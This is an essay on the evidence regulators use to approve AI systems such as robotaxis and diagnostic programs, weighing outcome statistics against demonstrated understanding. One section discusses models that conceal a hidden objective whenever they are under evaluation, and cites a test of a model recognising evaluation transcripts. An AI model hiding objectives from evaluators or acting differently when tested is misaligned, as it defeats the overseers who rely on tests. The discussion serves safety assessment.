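# Outcome statistics and demonstrated understanding as grounds for deploying AI

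## The two grounds for approval and the problem of changing conditions

Outcome statistics and demonstrated understanding are two kinds of evidence for deciding whether an AI system may do work in which it can hurt people, such as driving a car or reading a medical scan. Outcome statistics are rates of harm or error measured over many cases, usually compared with the rates for the people or tools the system would replace. Demonstrated understanding is evidence that the system draws the distinctions people consider essential, for example between a stopped school bus and a stopped delivery van.

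The two kinds of evidence can conflict. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reports that its cars covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Cars from the same fleet also drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, violations that an injury count misses when nobody is hurt. Most of these incidents came after a software fix, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining whether the fix failed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

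### Two grounds for approval

A regulator who approves a system on outcome statistics requires its measured harm to be lower than that of the humans or tools it replaces. In driving, this requirement is usually called positive risk balance. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman describes the standard calculation as incidents divided by miles. Medicine offers a precedent, because doctors routinely prescribe therapies on outcome evidence without fully knowing how the therapies work. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) proposes that AI systems that prescribe drugs be required to report their uncertainty about each decision, and it treats doctors' reliance on outcome evidence as a reasonable objection to that proposal.

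Approval on demonstrated understanding proceeds distinction by distinction. An essential distinction is a difference between situations that people hold must change what the system does, however rarely it affects the totals. Rarity matters here for an arithmetical reason. Suppose that a car spends a share pᵢ of its miles in situations of type i, and causes hᵢ harms per mile there. Its overall rate of harm is

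R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

If encounters with stopped school buses make up one mile in 100,000, the rate of harm in those encounters could be 1,000 times the average elsewhere and R would rise by only about 1%. Finding out how the car behaves around school buses therefore requires examining those encounters separately.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) combines the two grounds. Its default is to refuse any system whose workings people cannot understand, unless the system clearly improves outcomes or efficiency.

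### What demonstrated understanding can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different achievements, and a system can manage one without the others.

In the least demanding sense, the system passes tests built around the distinction. A tester presents the car with a school bus whose stop arm is out, the same bus with the arm folded, and a yellow delivery van, and records what the car does. This is behavioural evaluation, which examines only outputs. Its weakness is that quite different processes can produce the same output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle from child psychology. Maxi's chocolate is in a blue cupboard, somebody moves it to a green one while he is away, and the language model has to predict where Maxi will look. A model may answer "blue" because it keeps track of what Maxi believes, or because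 the puzzle and its answer were in the training data. Testers can rule out some explanations by varying the story, for instance by giving the cupboards transparent doors, but the evidence remains indirect.

Another demand is that the system give correct reasons. A program that finds pneumonia on a chest X-ray might highlight the cloudy patch of lung, and a doctor would rightly prefer that to a highlighted hospital label in the corner. But a post hoc explanation, one produced after the fact, may not describe what caused the output. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues showing that language models that write out their reasoning often failed to mention hints they had used. A system can also give correct reasons but fail to act well. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) distinguishes systems that act successfully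 but give a made-up account of the mechanism from systems that diagnose a problem but cannot act on the diagnosis effectively.

The most demanding sense requires the system to represent the distinction internally and use it. Evidence for this comes from interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the raw material of this study as the model's activations (the numbers that arise inside it as it processes an input) and the parameters that produce them. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain what a convincing finding requires, using a feature that researchers located in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images, and it responds most strongly to that bridge, so it is not a detector of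 bridges in general. It also affects the model's answers. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. A supposed school-bus feature in a car would need the same checks, since it might respond to any large yellow vehicle.

The last of these checks is easy to underrate. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues that found a gap of 53 percentage points between the hazard information detectable inside a model and what its output reflected. Because information can be present in a model without affecting its output, van Duijn and colleagues rank evidence of causal use above the other kinds, though they find little of it. Such work requires access to a model's weights, the parameters set in training, which limits most of it to small models and narrow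 tasks. A city official can run a school-bus test on a car without seeing its software, but would need the manufacturer's cooperation to inspect its internals.

All three senses concern what the system does or contains, not how well people understand it. Engineers know exactly how a timed traffic light works, but the light cannot tell a bus from a van. The debate is about evidence for deployment and does not depend on whether machines are conscious. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* explicitly states that its functional criteria attribute no mental states. A car that stops for school buses in every test, through a mechanism that researchers have traced, would supply the evidence whether or not it experiences anything.

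### Three forms of distribution shift

People gather both kinds of evidence from particular roads, patients and software versions, then rely on it elsewhere or later. Distribution shift is a change in conditions between gathering the evidence and using the system. Each of its main forms changes a different part of the sum for R.

New places or patients add situations for which nobody has measured h, as when a fleet with a good record in Phoenix starts work in a city with snow, or a scan-reading program developed on adults goes to a children's hospital. The rate may well stay good after such a move. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo said that its safety performance stayed robust as it added airport service and expanded to Atlanta. Over more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, it counted 86% fewer injury-involving crashes than the human benchmark.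 Waymo could calculate that figure only after its cars had driven those miles.

The mix of familiar situations can also change, so that the shares p shift while every h stays the same. A robotaxi company might take on more late-night trips between bars and fewer suburban commutes, or a hospital might offer the general public a cancer test that it had used on patients referred by specialists. In the hospital's case, the share of alarms that are correct can fall sharply. Suppose that in both groups the test catches 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. Among 10,000 referred patients, of whom one in ten has cancer, it gives 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so two alarms in three are correct. Among 10,000 members of the public, of whom one in 200 has cancer, it gives 45 correct alarms and about 498 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve is correct.

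Finally, changing the system changes the values of h, even for the same roads and patients. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August 2025 introduced a fault that let Waymo's cars stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus was still stopped. Similarly, a retrained diagnostic model might do better on common tumours and worse on a rare one. Koopman warns that every software update, change of vehicle equipment and expansion into new areas can make past data a weaker predictor of future harm.

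### Why shift matters to both grounds

A system's rate of harm is measured under particular conditions and may not hold under others. This is the main reason to want more than a rate. People value understanding because they expect it to carry over to new conditions. For example, a driver who knows why one stops for a school bus will also stop for an unfamiliar make of bus in an unfamiliar town.

Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues in which the expectation was met on a small scale. The researchers trained a small model on sums that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The model soon answered all its training sums correctly but still failed on sums it had not seen. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers inspected its parameters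 and made targeted interventions, which showed that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle and to add them by combining the rotations. Its score on the training sums was perfect both before and after this change, so telling whether it had memorised answers or found the rule required testing it on new sums or examining its internal workings.

Unlike a road, however, modular arithmetic is a closed world. Even in a closed world, a model may represent a distinction without always using it. Researchers found that a model trained on the board game Othello kept an internal record of the board, and that editing the record changed the moves it proposed. But the model seemed to rely on the record less in the last moves of a game. The researchers hypothesized that simpler rules of thumb become easier to use as the board fills up. Similarly, passing a school-bus test in daylight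 does not establish that a model would pass it in fog.

The forms of shift weaken the two grounds to different degrees. If the mix of situations changes, the old overall rate no longer applies, but evaluators who have measured each situation separately can recompute R with the new shares. A system that reliably draws a distinction will also keep drawing it, however often the distinction comes up. Demonstrated understanding is most useful when the system is deployed in new places, provided that the understanding carries over. A software update can undermine both grounds, because it can change the internals that researchers inspected as well as the behaviour that produced the crash record.

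### The human benchmark

An AI system's rate of harm also has to be compared with a human benchmark, which is the rate that human drivers or clinicians would produce in comparable conditions. This benchmark has to be estimated. Waymo's analysts start with police-reported crashes and the miles that people drive in the cities where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles on the types of road that its cars use, which excludes freeways. They then adjust the count of injury crashes upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of these are never reported to the police. Finally, they weight the human figures towards the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most.

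The human benchmark depends heavily on how a fleet's miles are divided between cities. Waymo puts it at 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The combined benchmark is about 2.9 for a fleet with 80% of its miles in Phoenix and 20% in San Francisco, and about 5.8 if those shares are reversed. If the fleet shifted from the first mix to the second and an analyst kept using 2.9, the fleet would look much worse than it was.

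The comparison also depends on which humans are counted. Koopman objects to comparing a new robotaxi, with modern safety equipment and good roads, to an average that includes drunk drivers, young drivers and cars more than 20 years old. That average makes the robotaxi look safer by comparison. Gaps in police records make human drivers look safer, and Waymo doesn't correct for them in its benchmark for serious injuries. The choice matters even more in medicine, where a program may do worse than a specialist but better than the general practitioner who would otherwise read the scan.

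### Evidence before and after release

Before release, developers can run simulations, staged tests and supervised trials, and can inspect the model. Crash counts at scale, complaints and the results of post-market monitoring (planned measurement of a product's performance after approval) become available only after release. Waymo makes a similar distinction, calling its crash comparison "retrospective validation" and evaluating readiness through its Safety Case. In general use, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Because the claim covers only those conditions, using the system outside them requires reassessing the argument.

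Outcome statistics can take so long to gather that the first decision to release a system has to rest partly on other evidence. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, that showing how reliably self-driving cars avoid deaths and injuries could take hundreds of millions of test miles, or in some cases hundreds of billions. Evidence of understanding is available earlier, but tests cover only the distinctions that somebody thought to include.

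A safety case has its own weakness, because it can be coherent even if nobody responsible has understood it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) links this risk to pressure for speed and to AI-generated paperwork, and proposes that auditors be able to assess how well decision-makers understand what they are approving. Konrad and colleagues rely more on checks after release. They want approval to cover one specific use, with monitoring for drift and preset triggers for restricting or withdrawing the system.

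## The arguments for each ground

Most arguments for putting outcome statistics first come from medicine. People who want demonstrated understanding have more varied reasons. Some also want better outcomes but disagree about how to achieve them, while others think that good overall results can hide something unacceptable.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should choose AI systems by their validated accuracy, even when nobody can say how a system reaches its answers. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote his warning that, unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

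1. Doctors rightly use treatments whose mechanism they do not know.
2. Plausible theories of mechanism have often led doctors to harm patients.
3. A less accurate system misses more disease and causes more needless tests.
4. So where people know little about the underlying causes, validated accuracy should come before explanation.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood without a settled account of why it helps. Radical mastectomy illustrates the second premise. Surgeons removed as much of the breast as they could because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

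London wants hospitals to confine each system to the tasks for which researchers have validated it, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and audit it as conditions change, rather than trust its score on a test set. His answer to a well-known counterexample relies largely on the first of these restrictions. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. A doctor who used these predictions to decide whom to send home would endanger patients with asthma. London replies that the network was right about who dies given the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. His reply depends on somebody noticing that the questions differ.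 Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, reply to London that two models can be equally accurate in one setting even though only one will stay accurate in others. They cite a program that separated photographs of huskies and wolves perfectly by checking for snow in the background. Testing it on more varied photographs would reveal the flaw if someone thought to include a wolf without snow. On this point, the comparison with drugs is weaker than London's argument requires. Patients differ, but aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can depend on some feature of the local scanner.

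Some defenders of outcome evidence already build domain knowledge into their standard. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors may trust an opaque system if it is reliable. Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that by reliability they mean more than a high score. A program that rated people's criminality from their faces would fail their standard even if it did well on a test, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality.

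London also limits his conclusion to fields where causal knowledge is poor. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where an engineer can explain why an arch bears its load. Driving is closer to engineering, since people know why cars stop for a school bus. A test of that distinction does not depend on a speculative theory, so London's argument gives little reason to waive it.

### The cost of delay

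If an automated system is already safer than people, waiting for better evidence leads to avoidable deaths. Suppose human drivers cause D deaths a year on the miles the system could take over, and it would prevent a fraction r of them. A delay of t years then leads to D × r × t avoidable deaths. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 1,000 deaths a year over 74 billion miles. A system that was 10% safer would cause 900, so each year of delay would lead to 100 avoidable deaths. Koopman and Widen credit a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves with popularising the idea that a 10% improvement should settle the decision to deploy.

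The calculation treats r as known, but r is hardest to know when a system is new, and even a measured r can mislead. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, entirely because of automatic emergency braking. Switching on the computer driver makes the same car more dangerous, but the benefit of the braking hides this. They call this a risk subsidy and cite a similar real case. Goodall estimated that early adopters of one driving-automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off, although their cars still did much better than the average American car. In such a case, people could save the lives by fitting automatic braking without deploying the automation yet.

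A bolder version of the argument is that extra deaths now are acceptable if deployment perfects the technology sooner. Koopman and Widen object that today's road users would bear a risk for the benefit of future ones, even though nobody knows whether or when the improvement will arrive.

But if r is known and comes from the automation, the argument is strong against keeping the whole fleet off the road. It is much weaker against a narrow condition, such as a ban on driverless operation near schools during the hours when buses stop there, because the cars would lose few miles and D × r would hardly change.

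### Licensing people without inspecting their reasoning

Societies let people do dangerous work without inspecting how they think. Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether demanding transparency from algorithms is therefore a double standard. They observe, in a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Konrad and colleagues develop the comparison with the example of a surgeon. A hospital lets her operate without a theory of how she thinks. It has evidence that she is competent in a defined role, it monitors her results, patients can sue her, and a board can withdraw her licence. If this is enough for a surgeon, regulators seem to have no good reason to insist on inspecting the inner workings of an equally competent machine.

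But medical boards look at more than death rates when they license surgeons, who must also train under supervision and sit examinations, some of which cover the mechanisms of disease. Konrad and colleagues accept this, and conclude that neither outcome statistics nor internal inspection is enough without institutions that can examine, monitor and withdraw AI systems. Learner drivers likewise have to show that they know the rules before they have any crash record. Equal treatment would therefore excuse an AI system from inspection of its internals, but not from tests of essential distinctions.

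Those tests may also reveal less about a machine than about a person. An examiner and a learner have similar eyesight and years of ordinary experience, so the examiner can assume that someone who recognises a traffic light will not confuse it with the moon. Buijsman recalls that Tesla's software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the highway. Konrad and colleagues point out that AI competence is uneven across similar tasks, so success at one is weak evidence of success at another. A fault in a driving program is also present in every car that runs it, whereas a surgeon's blind spot harms only her own patients. These differences can make a stricter standard for machines fair, because the same evidence supports a weaker prediction about a machine than about a person.

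Buijsman adds that human explanations are useful even when imperfect. A colleague who hears a surgeon's reasons can check them against the scan and disagree. For this purpose, it matters less whether those reasons describe what happened in the surgeon's brain.

### Accuracy in the hands of doctors

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept London's aim of better health but dispute that greater accuracy necessarily achieves it. A diagnostic program that advises doctors helps patients only if the doctors act well on its advice. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing the algorithm make even a minor mistake, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion, and they do so more readily when the algorithm seems opaque. A less accurate program that doctors can interpret may therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they cannot.

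An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases. An opaque program is right in 95%, but doctors follow it only half the time, whether or not it is right. They end up right in 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5% of cases. If an interpretable program is right in 92% and doctors follow it nine times in ten, they end up right in 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.8%.

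Buijsman collects experiments in which accuracy was lost in this way, though none of them involved doctors. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. People without the system were right in 55.5% of cases and people with it in 53.9%, because when they disagreed with the system they usually kept their own answer. People can also rely too heavily on a system. Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI assistance in assessing job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

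These results count against approving a program on its accuracy alone, but not against approving it on outcome statistics. A trial could compare patients whose doctors use the opaque program with patients whose doctors use the interpretable one, and the result would include the effects of both aversion and complacency. London already asks for trials that measure effects on patients. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, the outcome-based case against it fails. The argument also does not apply to a robotaxi, because the system steers the car without going through a human.

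Hatherley and colleagues also reply with an argument from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as many medical records do. If she is right about a particular task, London's third premise fails for that task, and nobody has to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), accept that simple models can match complex ones on such data, but they expect a real loss of accuracy in image recognition and genetic analysis, which involve far more inputs.

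### Conditions beyond net risk

Koopman and Widen ask readers to imagine that automated cars halve road deaths, but that every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They expect the public to reject this outcome, and conclude that positive risk balance is necessary but insufficient. They add five further criteria:

- Automation must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups, such as pedestrians, children or road workers.
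- Negligent driving by the computer must be vanishingly rare.
- Developers must follow the industry's own safety standards.
- Each type of behaviour must be free of unreasonable risk, whatever the total.
- Developers must deal with ethical concerns, including who answers for a crash and whether disadvantaged districts bear the risks of testing.

Let Aᵍ be the harm to group g when computers drive, and Hᵍ the harm to the same group when people drive. Positive risk balance requires ΣAᵍ < ΣHᵍ, while a strict ban on risk transfer requires Aᵍ ≤ Hᵍ for every protected group. Koopman and Widen quote an example from Goodall, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, so the cars satisfy positive risk balance, but the increase in pedestrian deaths violates the ban on risk transfer.

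The most serious objection to a strict ban is that refusing such a fleet means accepting 900 additional deaths. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the ban could limit the safety benefit. The ban also depends on how people define the groups. If the groups are small enough, almost any new technology will raise the risk for at least one of them, and the counts will be too low to separate a real increase from chance. The ban is more plausible if it covers only a few groups chosen in advance, especially people who gain nothing from the cars and cannot avoid them.

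The argument about negligence starts from how courts treat people. Courts decide guilt on the facts of the case, so a spotless 40-year record does not excuse a drunk driver who runs a red light. Koopman and Widen write that somebody who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They conclude that a computer driver's negligence should not be excused either, even if its death rate is half that of human drivers.

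A defender of outcome statistics can accept all of this about courts and still deploy the fleet, because compensating the victim of a crash is a different decision from permitting a technology. A surgeon who is liable for one negligent operation may keep her licence, and a regulator could make a manufacturer pay in full for every red-light crash while letting its cars drive. This reply works best when the negligent acts are scattered. If the car runs red lights in a pattern that its maker could correct at reasonable cost, a good overall safety record does not excuse failing to correct it.

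Most of these conditions limit what a single total can justify. Regulators can check several of them with more detailed counts, such as injuries by type of victim or red lights run per thousand intersections. Where those counts accumulate too slowly, regulators can test a car's behavior directly, for example around children near school buses.

### Two models with the same record

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that more testing may not rule out a hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective whenever it is under evaluation can give exactly the same answers in every test as a model that has none. An evaluator who sees only those answers cannot tell the models apart, and so cannot establish that a hidden objective is absent.

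Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the argument precise:

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(record | hidden objective) ÷ P(record | no hidden objective)

If concealment is perfect, the two probabilities are equal and the odds do not change, however many tests the evaluator runs. But suppose the deceptive model gives an answer that reveals its objective once in 1,000 tests on average, with each test independent of the others, and the honest model never gives such an answer. After 3,000 clean tests the ratio is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the odds of a hidden objective have fallen to about a twentieth of what they were. The strength of this evidence therefore depends heavily on whether a model can recognise a test. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, had to tell transcripts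 of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for measuring bias, setting bounds on robustness and showing that a capability is present, but not for proving that a model has no hidden objective or will not deceive. Most perception systems in cars and scanners belong with the cases where behavioural tests suffice. A program that identifies wolves by the snow around them performs as well as a sound one as long as every wolf is in snow, but it does not change its behaviour to pass a test, and a tester can expose the flaw with a photograph of a wolf on grass. Seth and Sankarapu's argument is stronger for AI agents that can tell when they are being tested.

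One objection is that aviation and medical-device regulators already manage well with tests and safety cases. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry limit how aircraft and devices can fail, and that regulators know those failures comparatively well, while advanced AI has no similar limits. Another objection is that developers could contain a model so that it does little damage whatever its aims. Seth and Sankarapu agree that containment is useful, but argue that it limits the risk only while it holds, and that some laws call for evidence about the model itself.

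They think the strongest objection is that evidence from inside a model could be just as fragile, because a developer might train a model to look right under inspection without changing what drives its behaviour. They therefore ask for agreement between three kinds of internal evidence: a probe (a simple classifier that reads a fact from the model's internal activity), an intervention on that activity, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. If such evidence cannot be reproduced, they want governments to require developers to make weaker claims. They would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release.

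Someone who trusts only outcomes can also answer that a hidden objective does no harm until the model acts on it, and that monitoring after release will then record the harm. That may be acceptable for a program that drafts letters, but it is a poor answer where the first harmful act could be catastrophic, because monitoring would detect the harm too late to prevent it.

### Explanations produced after the fact

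One apparent compromise is to keep the accurate black box and add a program that explains it. Babic and colleagues distinguish this from interpretable AI, in which people can follow the function that makes the decision. The black box f turns an input x, such as a scan, into a prediction f(x). A common kind of post hoc explainer looks for a simpler function g whose outputs are close to those of f, often only for inputs that resemble x. It fits g to the predictions of f, not to the patients' true diagnoses. The doctor gets g as the explanation, but f still makes the decision.

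Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" because the reasons g offers need not be those behind the prediction. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a quite different explanation, and a tidy explanation may make doctors overconfident. Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should not require such explanations for approval, and should put more weight on clinical trials that show how a device performs when its users operate it.

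The identical-record problem strengthens their case. If every wolf in the data stands in snow, a function g that relies on the animal's snout can match the outputs of f as well as one that relies on the snow. An explainer that uses only inputs and outputs cannot determine which is correct. Some methods, such as certain heatmaps, avoid this version of the problem by using the network's internal calculations, but Rudin objects that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the network uses, not how it uses them.

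Joshua Hatherley listed similar weaknesses in a 2023 paper with Sparrow and Howard, but has since defended post hoc explanations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring's *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) grants that these explanations only approximate a model's reasoning. It argues that they can still be useful, since scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and patients rely on experts whose stated reasons do not describe what happened in their brains. An approximation can help a doctor predict how the output would change if the patient's data were different and, combined with facts about how the developer built and tested the system, help the doctor justify a decision. The paper cites some experiments in which explanations made teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and others in which explanations made no difference or did harm.

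The two positions are largely compatible, since Babic and colleagues object to a legal requirement, while Hatherley and colleagues defend a tool that clinicians may find useful. Hatherley and colleagues concede that post hoc explanations cannot reliably detect a model's dependence on a spurious correlation, and this matters more for deciding whether to deploy a system. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a system draws an essential distinction. If explanations help doctors, the benefit should appear in trials of doctors using the system, where it counts as outcome evidence.

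### Whether understanding matters in itself

Suppose a regulator knew every future outcome of deploying a system, for every group of people and in all conditions, including ones nobody has yet encountered. If the regulator still had a reason to ask for demonstrated understanding, that understanding would have some value beyond predicting outcomes.

If a regulator already knew that a car would stop for every school bus, even in fog and in unfamiliar towns, there would be little reason to trace the mechanism, because doing so would not make anyone safer. The same holds for a program that looks for tumours. In both cases, understanding is valuable because it helps predict what the system will do.

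Babic and colleagues oppose a general requirement for explanations, but they make an exception for systems that allocate something between people, such as one that decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. There they would accept a less accurate model with rules that everyone can read in advance, for the sake of a fair procedure. Buijsman calls reasons of this kind procedural and separates them from reasons based on outcomes. He cites Vredenburgh, who argues that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests, and Lazar, who argues that those who hold power over others owe them reasons even if the results are the best possible.

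However, procedural reasons do not always require an explainable model, because people can sometimes explain the final decision themselves. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose program automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee judges all the others without AI help, so anyone whose claim fails can get reasons from the person who rejected it. In another of his examples, a program suggests which tests to run for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor makes the diagnosis and can explain it from the test results.

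Negligence also remains an objection in the thought experiment, at least in part. Many people would still object to a fleet that ran red lights and killed pedestrians, even if they knew that it killed fewer than human drivers would. They would be objecting to how the cars behave towards others, so a complete account of the cars' internal workings would not satisfy them, but always stopping at red lights would, even without such an account.

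### Who decides which distinctions are essential

Legislatures have already decided that drivers must treat school buses differently, and traffic law supplies a list of such distinctions that developers did not write. Developers may still disagree with the law. Tesla programmed one driving feature to roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour and had to recall the cars. Koopman and Widen think a manufacturer that finds a traffic law too strict should obey it while lobbying to change it.

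Where no law settles the matter, technical standards leave much of it undecided. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares their definitions of safety. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, treats a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which leaves open whose concepts count. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, makes safety depend on what the safety case defines as acceptable. Whoever writes the safety case therefore has considerable freedom to choose which distinctions the system must draw, and a developer that writes its own has an interest in choosing those its system already draws.

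Konrad and colleagues propose that technical evaluators, specialists in the field and people affected by the system assess a specific use against criteria declared in advance. The groups would publish their disagreements, including minority reports, and a named institution would take responsibility for the decision. This is slower than letting a developer decide, and the institution would still have to make the decision if the groups disagreed.

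One argument for including affected people is that they notice problems that outcome statistics can miss. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work, for example by blocking crews or driving into closed scenes. According to Koopman and Widen, nobody definitively showed that these incidents had injured anyone, so an injury count would have left them out. Firefighters could see that a car should behave differently at an emergency scene than in an ordinary traffic jam. But every distinction that such groups add takes time to test, so the people who write the list are also deciding how much delay to accept.

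## What statistical theory says a safe record can prove

How long a regulator has to wait for outcome statistics depends mainly on how rare the harm is. Deaths require the longest wait because human drivers cause so few of them per mile.

### Miles without a death

Suppose that a fleet causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile, and that events on one mile do not affect the next. The probability that it drives n miles without causing a death is

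P(no deaths in n miles) = e^(−rn)

A regulator who wants 95% confidence that r is below a limit b can find the distance n at which a fleet with a rate of b would have a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−bn) = 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/b, or about 3/b.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is below the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That is slightly more than Waymo's fleet had driven by June 2026. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. The public would then bear the risk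 while the evidence was collected.

The 275-million-mile figure depends on several choices. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles, while 99% confidence would raise it to 422 million. At the higher human death rate that Koopman and Widen use, one per 74 million miles, 95% confidence would require 222 million miles. Leaving motorcyclists out of the human figure would lower the death rate used as the limit and lengthen the test. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

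Here, 95% confidence means that a fleet no better than the limit would have produced such a clean record at most one time in 20. This is easy to mistake for a 95% chance that the fleet is as safe as human drivers. Calculating that chance also requires some estimate of how likely it was before the test.

### Showing an improvement on human drivers

A clean 275 million miles would show only that the fleet is no worse than people. Showing that it is better by a modest margin takes far longer, because the analyst has to tell two similar rates apart. Let H be the human rate and A the improvement, so that the fleet's true rate is (1 − A)H. Kalra and Paddock's formula then comes to

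n = (1 − A)/A² × (1.645 + 0.842)²/H

The 1.645 means that a fleet only as safe as human drivers has at most a 5% chance of being declared safer, and the 0.842 means that a fleet that really is safer has an 80% chance. For a 20% reduction in deaths, n is about 11 billion miles. Dropping the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion, but a fleet that was 20% safer would then fail the test half the time. For a 5% reduction, n is 215 billion miles.

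More common harms need much less driving:

| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Data from large fleets can therefore settle questions about injuries years before it can settle the same questions about deaths. A regulator who approves a fleet on its injury record has to assume that deaths will fall too, which is plausible but does not follow from the injury count.

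Kalra and Paddock call their own results optimistic because they treat the human death rate, H, as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. Allowing for uncertainty in H would increase the number of test miles required. A weaker claim, for instance that the fleet is at most slightly worse than human drivers, might require fewer miles.

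### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

Strigini (2021) pointed out in a talk that researchers had known since at least 1993 that operational testing alone cannot establish very high reliability, and concluded that assessors have to count everything they knew before the driving started. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them do this without claiming to know more than they do. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) gave an early version for expert judgements about software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

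Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate. Nobody can justify one for a new car, and when the data contain few deaths or none, the invented details can decide the answer. Zhao and colleagues need only three numbers:

- the engineering goal g, which in their example is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers
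- the assessor's confidence θ, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal
- a floor below which no car's rate can fall, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. They use one death per 10¹⁵ miles.

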